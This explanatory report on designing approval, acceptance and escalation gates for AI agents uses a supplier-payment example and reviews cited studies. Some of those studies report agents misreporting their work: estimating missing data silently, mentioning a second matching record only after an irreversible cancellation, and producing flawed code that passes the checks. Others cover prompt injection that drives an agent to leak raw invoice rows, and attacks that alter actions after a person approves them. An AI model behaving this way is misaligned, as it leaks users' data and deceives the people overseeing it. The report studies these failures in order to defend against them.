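In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a design for the problem in the clerk's prompt, where each step looks acceptable but the combination doesn't. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's restriction.

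Their design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps its own record of what the agent does and never relies on the agent's account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the ledger links that file to everything the agent read to make it. The link remains even if nobody knows which parts the agent copied, so report.csv stays connected to the raw rows through any number of later steps.

When the agent asks to send the file, the screen shows the exact wording of the user's original restriction, then the exact tool, file and recipient. A short statement of the combined effect appears directly above the buttons and begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The reviewer can open the recorded steps that support the statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the effect with the restriction.

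The experiment, published in November 2026, compared four interfaces:

- **A conventional prompt** gave a short description of the action.
- **An exact-action prompt** added the details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- **A chronological log** also included the original instruction and every earlier step in time order.
- **The ledger** contained the same facts as the log, arranged around the combined effect.

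Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Each volunteer judged 12 proposals, six harmful and six harmless, from agents handling email and calendars, documents or procurement. This gave 960 decisions in total. The table gives the unsafe approval rate (the share of harmful proposals that people approved) and the legitimate approval rate (the share of harmless proposals that they approved).

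| | Conventional | Exact action | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

People approved more than half of the harmful proposals with the conventional prompt and about a quarter with the ledger. Most of that improvement came from giving people the facts, since the unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 between the log and the ledger.

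Only that last step tests the ledger's arrangement, because the log holds the same facts. Reviewers gave 29 unsafe approvals out of 120 with the ledger and 39 out of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The arrangement may therefore have had no effect. A company that can't build the ledger can still get most of the measured benefit by showing reviewers the instruction, the exact action and the earlier steps.

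The fuller screens also had drawbacks. Legitimate approvals fell from 110 out of 120 with the conventional prompt to 103 with the ledger. Unsafe approvals fell much further, so people weren't simply refusing everything, but separating better judgement from greater caution takes a signal detection analysis. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log (95% interval 0.1 to 11.0), but they still took twice as long as with the conventional prompt and found the work considerably more demanding.

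Suppose these rates held for the payments team, which has 96 prompts a day, five of them harmful. With the conventional prompt, the clerk would approve almost three harmful actions a day, compared with about one with the ledger. But with the ledger, the clerk would also wrongly refuse about 13 harmless actions instead of eight, and spend 53 minutes on prompts instead of 26. That is probably a good trade when each mistake could cost $50,000. However, a screen this detailed is practical only for the few actions that the sorting sends to a person.

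The rates probably wouldn't be exactly the same in a real workplace, because half of the proposals in the experiment were harmful and the volunteers had nothing at stake. A clerk who sees a harmful request only occasionally may be less alert.

The ledger didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such proposals with the log and seven of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress too much, and that these cases may need a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

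The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test without people, the software behind the ledger detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and flagged six as having too little evidence to decide. When part of the record was missing, it caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. Nobody has tested whether reviewers notice when a statement is wrong, and a confident but false statement could be worse than a plain log.

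### What is still unknown

An agent may fill a gap in its information without mentioning it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

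Agents can also leave out something they have found. In tests described in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), an agent sometimes saw a second record that matched the user's request. In one version of the test, 12 agents went ahead with a reversible action, and 11 of them told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, mentioned the other match in 63% of the cases where it made an irreversible cancellation, but only after cancelling. A clerk whose company has two suppliers with similar names needs to know about the other match before the payment is made.

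The prompt therefore needs to show what is unknown even if the agent doesn't report it. For payments, the owner can list the evidence that every change of bank details requires, such as a record of a phone call to the supplier, and have the software show what is missing. The ledger's software similarly reports "unknown" separately from "violation", and Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknowns to a person with a description of the missing evidence. Reviewing these would be a better use of the clerk's time than reviewing clear violations, which the gate can block.

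### How a clearer screen can mislead

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried to design a better display. In a second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct, using different summaries of its work. They spotted wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap is only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

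The third study, with 12 new people, compared the agent's ordinary record with a display built around that list. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Links led to the relevant evidence.

The average time people took to correctly identify an error fell from 271 seconds to 230. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1%. People's average confidence when they wrongly accepted an answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. These results are tentative because so few people took part, and even the gain in speed could be due to chance. The rise in false confidence was the largest effect, but its 95% interval only just excludes zero.

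The ticks may have contributed to this. They were based on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A payment prompt that showed "Supplier verified ✓" would be just as dangerous if the agent had verified the supplier by reading the email.

A tick can mislead even when it is accurate. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent's code sometimes had a hidden flaw but passed the checks provided. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they missed the flaw in 43 of 71 tasks and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43. A prompt should therefore state what a check covered. "The amount matches the purchase order" is harder to misread than "All checks passed", which a clerk could take to include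 the bank account.

A warning meant to counter overconfidence can lead people to relax instead. In an experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with an agent whose work contained problems. They saw a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside each answer, or an alert that interrupted them when something looked suspicious. Those who saw the reminders or alerts but didn't notice a problem often reported trusting the agent more afterwards. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as a sign of a well-made system. The evidence is a chart of self-reported trust and participants' comments, so reassurance from warnings is better treated as a plausible danger than as a measured effect.

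Interrupting people did help them notice problems. About 9% of those shown the disclaimer noticed something wrong, compared with 20% of those given reminders and 25% of those given alerts. These figures are approximate because the paper gives inconsistent group sizes. The alerts helped much more where checking was easy. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% for an email task. A warning about the supplier's new account should therefore come with an easy way to check the account.

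### Rewriting the supplier payment prompt

Here is a better prompt for the clerk.

> **Pay Delmar Packaging $50,000 into an account we have never used?**
>
> **Your instruction:** "Pay this month's invoices." Company rule: a person must approve every change of bank details.
>
> **If you approve:** the agent will replace the account on Delmar's record (ending 4417, used for 23 payments) with one ending 9082. It will then pay invoice 1183 into the new account.
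>
> **Source of the new account number:** an email that arrived today at 8:41. [Open the email]
>
> **Can anyone undo this?** You can restore the old account number. We can't recover the payment unless the receiving bank returns it.
>
> **Not known:** whether Delmar has changed banks. We have no record of a call to check. Phone number on file since 2023: 555-0142.
>
> **If nobody answers:** both actions stay on hold. The invoice is due on Friday.
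>
> Approve both · Refuse both · Ask the finance manager · Report a mistake

The biggest change is that one prompt replaces two. The gate looks up the supplier's unpaid invoices before asking about the new bank details, so the clerk can judge the change and the payment together. The approval covers only these accounts and this amount. If the agent alters either afterwards, the gate asks for approval again, as Hossain and colleagues also recommend.

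The title contains the most unusual fact so that people who skim will see it. It doesn't mention fraud because the company doesn't know whether this is fraud, and staff would soon stop believing a prompt that warned of fraud at every genuine change of bank.

The prompt shows the clerk's instruction word for word below the title. In the ledger experiment the user had set an explicit restriction, but "Pay this month's invoices" contains none, so the prompt also shows the company's rule about bank details.

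The account history comes from the payment system and the arrival time from the mail server. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a panel for the agent's own reasons, but they are left out here because they would probably sound sensible ("The supplier has notified us of new bank details"), and a reasonable-looking process misled many of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants. If the owner wants to include the reasons, they should be behind a link and clearly marked as the agent's.

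The line about undoing gives a separate answer for each of the two actions, because a single label such as "partly reversible" would hide an important difference between them. The phone number makes it easy to do the missing check. It comes from the old supplier record because a fraudster could have put a different number in the email.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests the line about what happens if nobody answers. Nobody seems to have tested it, but it adds only one sentence and lets the clerk make the phone call without worrying that the payment will go out in the meantime. The due date shows how long the clerk has.

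The prompt no longer has an "Always allow for this supplier" button. A supplier's name stays the same when its account changes, so the button would have allowed payments to any account that anyone later managed to add to the record. Staff can instead pass the question on or dispute the prompt itself, though these options work only if somebody responds.

The new prompt is over a hundred words long. That would be far too long for a $400 payment to an account long on file, but the rules let such a payment through without asking the clerk.

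## Designing the option to accept

The clerk phones Delmar Packaging on the number from 2023, learns that the company has changed banks, and clicks "Approve both". The clerk has taken responsibility for the risk on the screen, which is that the $50,000 going to account 9082 may never come back. The clerk hasn't accepted the risk that the agent will misread next month's invoices, or that somebody will steal its bank login. Risks like these remain after the owner has set every limit and added every check, and someone has to accept them before the agent starts work.

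Staff can accept the risk of a single action or of a whole deployment. If nobody explicitly accepts the risk of the deployment, the blame for a bad design can easily fall on the clerk who approved the last payment.

### Who can accept the remaining risk

*Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), an established framework from the US standards agency NIST, gives the decision to accept a system's risk to a senior person called the authorizing official. Other people can collect evidence and give advice, but the official can't delegate the explicit acceptance of risk. The system's owner receives the decision and has to follow any conditions attached to it.

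These officials either oversee the system's budget or answer for the work it supports, according to CSF Tools' *CA-6*, which reproduces a related NIST control. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical industries, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. This is a practical reason to choose such an official, because someone who can't spend more doesn't have both options.

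In the payments example, the agent's owner prepares the case for using it and probably wants it approved. The finance manager should sign, because they have authority over large payments and would have to explain a loss. When signing, the finance manager can also allow the clerk to approve single payments up to a stated amount. The clerk is then responsible for checking each payment properly, and the finance manager for the decision to rely on an agent and a clerk. This division of work adapts NIST's framework, which covers information systems in general.

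### What to record

A log entry such as "Approved, 10:42" doesn't show what the clerk knew or how far the approval extends. The company could record the following at each level.

| Field | One action | The deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action or permission | Replace account 4417 with 9082 on Delmar's record, then pay invoice 1183 ($50,000) into 9082 | Pay up to $1,000 without asking, to accounts unchanged for 90 days, with a limit of $20,000 a day. Ask about everything else |
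| Who accepted, and on what authority | The clerk, who may approve payments up to $50,000 and confirmed changes of bank details | The finance manager, who answers for supplier payments |
| Reason and known risk | "Called 555-0142 at 10:35. Their accounts team confirmed 9082." We may not recover the money | Saves 30 hours a week. In tests, the agent paid the wrong supplier twice, both times under $400 |
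| Scope | Once | Supplier payments from one bank account |
| Expiry | Five minutes after approval | 90 days after sign-off |
| Reopens if | The account, amount or invoice changes | The agent gets a new model, tool or limit, or pays the wrong account |

The deployment column follows NIST's list closely. An authorization decision has to include its terms and conditions, an end date or a schedule for review, and any events that trigger an earlier review. For single actions, Tsipursky's November 2026 opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* recommends also recording which agent made the request and which version of the proposal the person saw. If the payment goes wrong, that version shows whether the clerk had a fair chance to notice the problem.

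Software can fill in everything except the reason for accepting. If staff had to give a reason every time, they would soon just type "OK", so the company should ask for one only when something is unusual, such as a new account. The reason should be something a colleague could check. The risk assessment template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires evidence rather than assertion in each row. An employee who phoned a supplier should therefore record the time of the call and the number dialled, not just "Supplier verified".

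The authority field can prevent mistakes as well as document them. If the invoice were for $80,000, the gate could remove the clerk's "Approve" button and leave the other options in place.

### Tying the approval to what the clerk saw

Suppose two minutes after the clerk approves the payment, a second email arrives: "Sorry, typo in our last message. The account ends in 5530." The agent updates the payment with the new account number. If the gate records only that the clerk approved invoice 1183, $50,000 will go to an account that nobody has checked, and the log will show that a person approved the payment.

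To prevent this, the gate has to tie the approval to the exact details on the screen:

1. It stores the account, amount and invoice, and builds the prompt from that stored copy.
2. It attaches the clerk's approval to the copy.
3. Just before the money leaves, it compares the outgoing payment with the copy.
4. If anything important differs, it cancels the approval and asks again.

The third step has to come last because the details can change after the user clicks to approve. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page that waits for the user to approve a payment to Alice, then substitutes a criminal's account as the browser submits the form. Any check run before the click would have passed. In the paper's tests, this trick completely defeated ordinary human approval.

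Some agent software is open to similar changes. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent and carry out its tool calls. They could measure how firmly an approval was tied to the action in eight of them, and in four of those eight, the action could still be changed after a person had approved it. Their defence is a gateway that the agent can't reach, which executes only a stored copy of the approved action. This is safer than comparing two versions because the agent can't supply a second one.

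European payment rules contain the same idea. Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the code that authorises certain electronic payments is valid only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to. A single code can cover a batch of payments if it is specific to the total and the payees, which would let the clerk approve 40 invoices at once. However, the text doesn't mention the amount for each payee, so a company should tie the code to those amounts too. Otherwise an agent could move $10,000 from one supplier's payment to another's without changing the total.

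The rule also refers to the payee rather than the account number. A payment can name Delmar as the payee and go to any account, so the company needs to include the account in the approval. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether and how to deploy an agent, gives the example of a banking assistant. The approval in that example covers the payee, account, amount, currency and date, among other details, and a change to any of them requires a new approval.

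Even an exact comparison can miss a change to information it doesn't cover. The command in the clerk's original prompt didn't include the account number, so a gate that compared only the command would let the payment through even if somebody had edited Delmar's record. Programmers face the same problem when they approve a file that relies on other files. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that in 296 of 542 commits (saved sets of changes to a project), the approved file stayed the same while files it relied on changed. The payments gate should look up the account number itself, store it with the approval, and look it up again before paying.

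One approval should also produce only one payment. If the connection fails after the bank accepts the payment, an agent might assume the payment failed and send it again. Cuneo and colleagues' design would instead check the bank's record to find out what happened.

Strict matching produces more prompts, including some for changes that hardly matter. A corrected invoice reference, for example, probably shouldn't make the clerk phone again. Tsipursky would cancel an approval after a material change to the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions, which is a reasonable list for payments. The owner needs to write such a list in advance, because an agent left to judge which changes are material could wrongly treat 5530 as a typo.

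None of this helps if the clerk approves the wrong thing. If the email had been fraudulent and the clerk had skipped the phone call, the gate would have let the $50,000 go to the fraudster because the clerk had approved it. Extra hardware may not help much either. In Pollishetty and Cargill's experiments, confirming on a second device added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation on the same machine.

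### Once, this session or always

The clerk's approval covered only Delmar's payment. Many products also let people accept a kind of action for the rest of a session or permanently, and each scope suits different work.

| Scope | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Large, unusual or irreversible actions | Too many prompts if it is the only option |
| This session | Repeated steps in one task, such as matching 40 invoices to suppliers | The session outlasts the task, or the agent reads a fraudulent email halfway through |
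| Always | Small, frequent actions within fixed limits | The rule outlives the reason for it |

An agent's session might last ten minutes or several days, so allowing an action for "this session" is a compromise that may be less safe than it looks. Tsipursky argues that approval for one payment shouldn't carry over to a later payment just because the user is still logged in. It would be clearer to tie the permission to a task and a time, as in "until the agent has matched these 40 invoices, or until 5 p.m."

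"Always" saves the most effort, and people use it very broadly. In Anthropic's published figures from June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code on the command line had written a rule that allows some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) without asking. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as "allow anything that starts with `python`". If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had in effect allowed the agent to run any code.

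Many of them may not have realised this. A rule that names Python looks like permission to use one program, but Python can run code that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. The "Always allow for this supplier" button on the clerk's old prompt also allowed more than it appeared to.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

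Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default, and they don't show how much harm the rules caused. Some of the sessions without checks may have run on isolated machines where little could go wrong. Still, it would be unwise to assume staff will keep their rules narrow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts often granted too much. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", perhaps because they wrote their rules before the prompts began, but they were also different people doing different work.

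A better "always" button would show the clerk the full rule before they agree to it: "For the next 90 days, pay Delmar up to $1,000 per invoice into the account ending 9082, and no more than $3,000 a month." Yan cites a system called Conleash, which similarly reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. The gate could also refuse rules broader than a set limit, or send them to the finance manager.

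Staff also need a page where they can see and cancel their rules. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents they examined let users change permissions later, but that research proposals mostly left this out. Old rules can also return unexpectedly. Claude Code's auto mode ignores very broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A company that adopts an automated reviewer should delete these broad rules.

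### Signing off an agent whose actions nobody can list

A deployment decision is also a kind of standing acceptance, and a much broader one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes why this decision is difficult. Under conventional risk management, an assessor examines each new activity before it starts. But a general-purpose agent has no complete list of activities, and it may behave differently when given the same task twice. Many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe.

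**Narrowing the agent's scope** is the usual response. If the payments agent can pay only accounts already on file, an assessor can review nearly everything it might do. But the agent can then no longer handle a supplier who changes banks, and Reid and colleagues warn that this approach restricts companies to narrow, procedural tasks.

An assessor could instead **approve the agent's plans**, one task at a time. People seem to examine plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them but only 3% of permission prompts. But someone has to read every plan, and a plan such as "pay the 40 invoices due this month" can leave out an important step, such as changing bank details, so the company would still need a separate approval for those changes.

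The company could also **review the agent at intervals** and extend its permissions as evidence builds, much as it would with an apprentice. NIST's framework allows a short authorization for testing, with restrictions such as fewer users, limited hours or extra logging. It also allows "ongoing authorization", which replaces the fixed end date with regular reviews. For this, the system must first pass a full initial review, and the organisation needs a working monitoring programme. NIST warns that ongoing authorization isn't practical unless software does a substantial part of the monitoring.

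The comparison with an apprentice also has limits. Reid and colleagues note that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable, so a person still has to be accountable for it. An agent can also change suddenly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) points out that updates to the model, tools or code can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after somebody completes it. A clean record is good evidence only if the company would have noticed a failure. For example, three months without a reported fraud is weak evidence if nobody has compared the payments with suppliers' statements.

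The finance manager can accept a limit on the damage an agent could do without knowing every action in advance. Cuneo and colleagues call the set of limits an "operating envelope". It covers the accounts, tools and counterparties the agent may use, how much it may do, which actions need approval, and how someone can revoke its access. They have not yet tested their method in a real organisation, but it is easy to apply to payments. If an agent can pay out up to $20,000 a day without approval, and the company checks its bank statements only once a month, the company could lose $440,000 over 22 working days before noticing. Daily checks would reduce that to about $20,000, so the finance manager may want to require them before signing.

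This works less well for harms with no obvious limit, such as a leak of confidential data. In that case, the company may have to deny the agent any access to the data.

Cuneo and colleagues also separate three questions that a sign-off meeting can confuse: whether the controls work, whether law and policy permit the deployment, and whether an accountable person accepts the remaining risk. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the others. In their fictional example, a bank approves building and testing the assistant but doesn't yet let customers use it.

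Once the agent is running, reducing its permissions should be easier than extending them. Cuneo and colleagues allow a protective response to narrow or suspend the agent's work, but require a new decision before anyone expands it. If the agent pays a wrong account, the security team could immediately cut its daily limit from $20,000 to zero, but restoring the limit would need the finance manager's signature.

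## Designing the option to escalate

Suppose the clerk has called Delmar Packaging twice to confirm its new account, but nobody has answered, and the invoice is due on Friday. Approving the payment would be a guess, and refusing it might leave a good supplier unpaid, so the clerk clicks "Ask the finance manager".

That button has to do more than send a message, or the decision will still be the clerk's.

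### From the click to the answer

1. Pause the action. The gate holds the change of bank details and the payment together, while the agent carries on with other invoices. The agent shouldn't do the waiting itself. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that on one of its services an agent that stops responding while it waits can lose its session after 15 minutes.

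2. Save the state before telling anyone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists what to keep when an action is about to take effect: the full contents of the call, a token that lets the other system recognise a repeat of the same request, and a checkpoint of how things stood beforehand. The gate can then release this exact payment on Thursday even if the agent has restarted in the meantime.

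3. Choose who decides. The owner could settle in advance that the finance manager answers questions about how much to risk, and the security team those about whether an email is genuine. AWS advises against letting a language model sort requests by risk if it has read the same untrusted content, such as the supplier's email.

4. Send the evidence. The manager needs everything on the clerk's screen, plus the reason for asking, the result of any checks and a link to the full record.

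5. Set a deadline, and settle now what happens if it passes.

6. Act on the answer. The manager isn't limited to yes or no. Under the five-plane design they can also approve a narrower or altered action, such as paying the invoice into Delmar's old account. Whatever they choose has to control the payment. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a review can record a rejection while the rejected action remains possible, which is what happens if the manager replies "no" by email and the gate never receives it.

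7. Tell the clerk the answer and the reason. "Refused. Delmar's accounts team says they haven't changed banks" prepares the clerk for the fraudster's next email. A bare "Refused" doesn't.

Some actions can wait without being escalated to a person. If the only thing missing is the result of an automatic check on the account holder's name, the gate can hold the payment until the result arrives, and escalate only if the result is late. The five-plane design calls this deferring.

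Each escalation could carry these fields.

| Field | The Delmar payment |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the account ending 9082 really Delmar's? |
| Exact action on hold | Replace account 4417 with 9082, then pay invoice 1183 ($50,000) into 9082 |
| Why the clerk is asking | Called 555-0142 at 10:35 and 11:20, no answer |
| What could go wrong | We can't recover the payment unless the receiving bank returns it |
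| Asked by | The clerk, Tuesday, 11:24 |
| Who decides | The finance manager, then the deputy |
| Answer needed by | Thursday, noon |
| If nobody answers | Goes to the deputy until Friday, 2 p.m., then the gate cancels it |
| Saved state | Stored copy of the action, request token, old account number |
| Answer | Decision, reason, name and time |

The clerk should have to type only the reason for asking. If the form takes five minutes, some clerks will guess instead of asking. The clerk can pick the question from a short menu, and software can fill in everything else up to the manager's answer. The log should also record when the manager received the question, as AWS recommends, so the company can work out how long answers take. If the manager approves, they have accepted the risk, and their answer becomes the acceptance record.

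### When nobody answers in time

AWS lists approval workflows without a time limit as a common mistake, because the agent's work can stall indefinitely when reviewers are away. An approval gate can do four main things when the time limit expires.

| At the deadline | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block: cancel the action | Irreversible actions with an unanswered doubt | Good suppliers get paid late, and the same question returns as a new request |
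| Hold: keep waiting | Work with no due date | Everybody forgets about it |
| Pass to a deputy | Urgent work that somebody else is competent to judge | The deputy knows less, or is away too |
| Proceed: let the action go ahead | Actions that are easy to undo and costly to delay | Silence counts as approval |

"Proceed" would be a bad choice for the Delmar payment, since a fraudster would only need to send the email on a day when the finance department was busy. It suits a correction to a postal address, provided somebody checks the change while it is still easy to undo. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, compares the average wait for a reviewer with how long someone has to undo the action before the harm grows. If a wrong address does no harm until the post goes out in an hour, and reviewers take two hours to answer, the review comes too late.

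The defaults also work in sequence. For Delmar, the gate holds the payment until Thursday noon, then passes it to the deputy, and cancels it on Friday at 2 p.m. if the deputy hasn't answered either. Somebody should then tell the supplier that the payment will be late. The company might have to pay a late fee and make an awkward phone call, but both are minor compared with the $50,000 at risk.

### When a doubt is worth escalating

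Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *E* the cost of escalating it. If the clerk approves without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If the clerk asks a second reviewer who never makes a mistake, the company pays *E* and loses nothing else. Asking is worthwhile when

*pL* > *E*, or equivalently *p* > *E*/*L*.

For the Delmar payment, *L* is $50,000. Suppose *E*, the cost of escalating, is $60, made up of $20 for staff time and $40 for the delay. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) splits this cost in the same way. The threshold is then 60/50,000, or 0.12%, so the clerk should escalate if the chance that the payment is fraudulent is more than about 1 in 830.

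Reviewers miss some harmful payments. If the finance manager catches a share *c* of them, the company still loses (1 − *c*)*pL* on average after asking, so asking is now worthwhile when *pL* > *E* + (1 − *c*)*pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *E*/(*cL*). For a manager who catches 80%, the threshold is 60/40,000, or 0.15%.

Both thresholds are probably far below the point at which a clerk would call a payment suspicious. If one in 200 emails announcing new bank details were fraudulent, an unchecked $50,000 payment would carry an expected loss of $250, and the clerk should ask even if the email looked fine. For a $400 payment, the thresholds are 15% and about 19%, so a mild doubt isn't enough reason to ask.

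These sums are based on the assumptions that a fraudulent payment would lose the whole $50,000, that the clerk would otherwise approve it, and that the manager never refuses a good payment. If the manager wrongly refuses 5% of good payments, and each wrong refusal costs $1,000 in late fees and lost goodwill, the cost of asking rises by about $50 and the threshold rises from 0.15% to 0.27%.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, include both kinds of reviewer error in a similar comparison. They also show that handing over a set of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than whoever would otherwise decide them. In their test, a model predicted which days the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon, and an expert reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time to improve on it. Escalating to a manager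 who knows less about Delmar than the clerk does may therefore not improve accuracy, however senior the manager is.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the clerk knows *p*, because nobody can tell a 0.1% chance of fraud from a 0.3% chance by intuition. The owner should do the calculation once and turn it into a rule that staff can follow, such as "Ask about any payment over $10,000 into a new account, unless you have confirmed the account by phone." The exception matters because a phone call costs far less than $60 and, if somebody answers, usually settles the question.

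Agents can also decide when to escalate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says an agent should escalate if its estimated chance of success is too low, or if the action is irreversible or would exceed a spending limit. Software can check the spending limit and look up which actions are irreversible, but the agent estimates its own chance of success and may be badly wrong.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and predicting whether hotel guests would cancel. Some models mostly acted on their own unless their accuracy fell to around 54%, while others still tended to escalate when it was over 91%. This threshold could differ widely even between models from the same family. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

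Telling one small model that a mistake was four times as bad as asking raised its share of right choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. When it also reasoned at length before choosing, it reached 78.8%. Training it to weigh the two step by step raised this to nearly 100%, but the prompts in that test stated how accurate each prediction was likely to be, and nobody gives a payments agent that number. All eight are now older models, and newer ones may judge themselves better. But a company that replaces one model with another could still unintentionally change how often its agent asks, so it is safer to base the rule on the amount and the account.

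### How long an answer takes

The $40 for delay was a guess, and the real figure depends on how busy the finance manager is. Suppose the manager takes ten minutes on average to decide an escalation, which gives a capacity of six an hour. If escalations arrive at random and decision times also vary at random, the average time to an answer, including the decision itself, is 1/(capacity − arrivals) hours, with both rates measured per hour.

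With the payments team's 96 prompts a day, clerks who escalate a third of them send the manager four an hour.

| Escalations per hour | Manager's time taken up | Average time to an answer | With two managers sharing the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 13 minutes |

From the top row to the bottom, escalations rise by less than half, but the time to an answer becomes more than six times as long. A manager who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear the backlog after an hour with many escalations. At six escalations an hour, half of the day's prompts, the backlog never levels off. According to *SARC*, which uses a version of this model for several reviewers, a company in that position has to add reviewers, escalate fewer actions, or block some kinds of action.

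A deputy helps a great deal by taking questions from the same queue all day, as the last column of the table shows, but much less by stepping in only at the deadline, because by then the question has already waited two days.

More careful decisions also lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how extra time on one check delays every other waiting task. If four cases arrive an hour and the manager spends 12 minutes on each decision instead of ten, capacity falls to five decisions an hour and the average time to an answer doubles from 30 minutes to an hour. The extra two minutes could still be worth it if they catch more fraud, but the comparison has to include the delay for everyone waiting.

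These are long-run averages, so a queue that starts empty on Monday morning takes a while to reach three hours. But the model leaves out the manager's meetings, lunch and other work, and fraud attempts often come in batches, so a real queue could easily be slower. The queue will also grow with the agents' output. In the simulation in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), escalations rise with the amount of work agents complete, and unanswered ones carry over to the next period. A company that doubles its agents without adding reviewers should expect both effects.

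When the manager can't answer every question, those with the largest expected saving should come first, regardless of when they arrived. Yu and colleagues show that this is the best use of a limited number of reviews. Suppose a review costs $60 and the manager catches 80% of fraud. Reviewing a $50,000 payment with a 0.5% chance of fraud then saves an average of $140 after the cost of the review. Reviewing a $2,000 payment with a 5% chance saves $20, so it should wait, even though it is ten times as likely to be fraudulent.

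Nobody seems to have measured how delay changes staff's willingness to escalate, but the incentives suggest that long waits discourage it. The clerk bears most of the burden of waiting, through calls from the supplier and a missed target, while the company bears most of the loss from fraud. A ten-minute wait barely disrupts the clerk's work, but after three hours the clerk has to come back to a half-forgotten case, perhaps after the end of a shift. Clerks will then probably stop asking about mild doubts, even though a threshold of 0.15% makes many of them worth asking about.

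If clerks give up and escalations fall from 5.7 an hour to four, the average time to an answer drops back to 30 minutes, and the finance manager may wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. It would help to show the usual waiting time beside the button and to exclude invoices on hold from the clerk's targets.

### Too much and too little escalation

Sending everything to the second reviewer can cost more than sending nothing, even though it feels safer. In Yu and colleagues' river test, one rule referred three-quarters of the days to an expert and caught 93% of the model's errors. Under the costs they assumed, it was still twice as expensive as a policy that weighed the costs automatically and referred no days to an expert.

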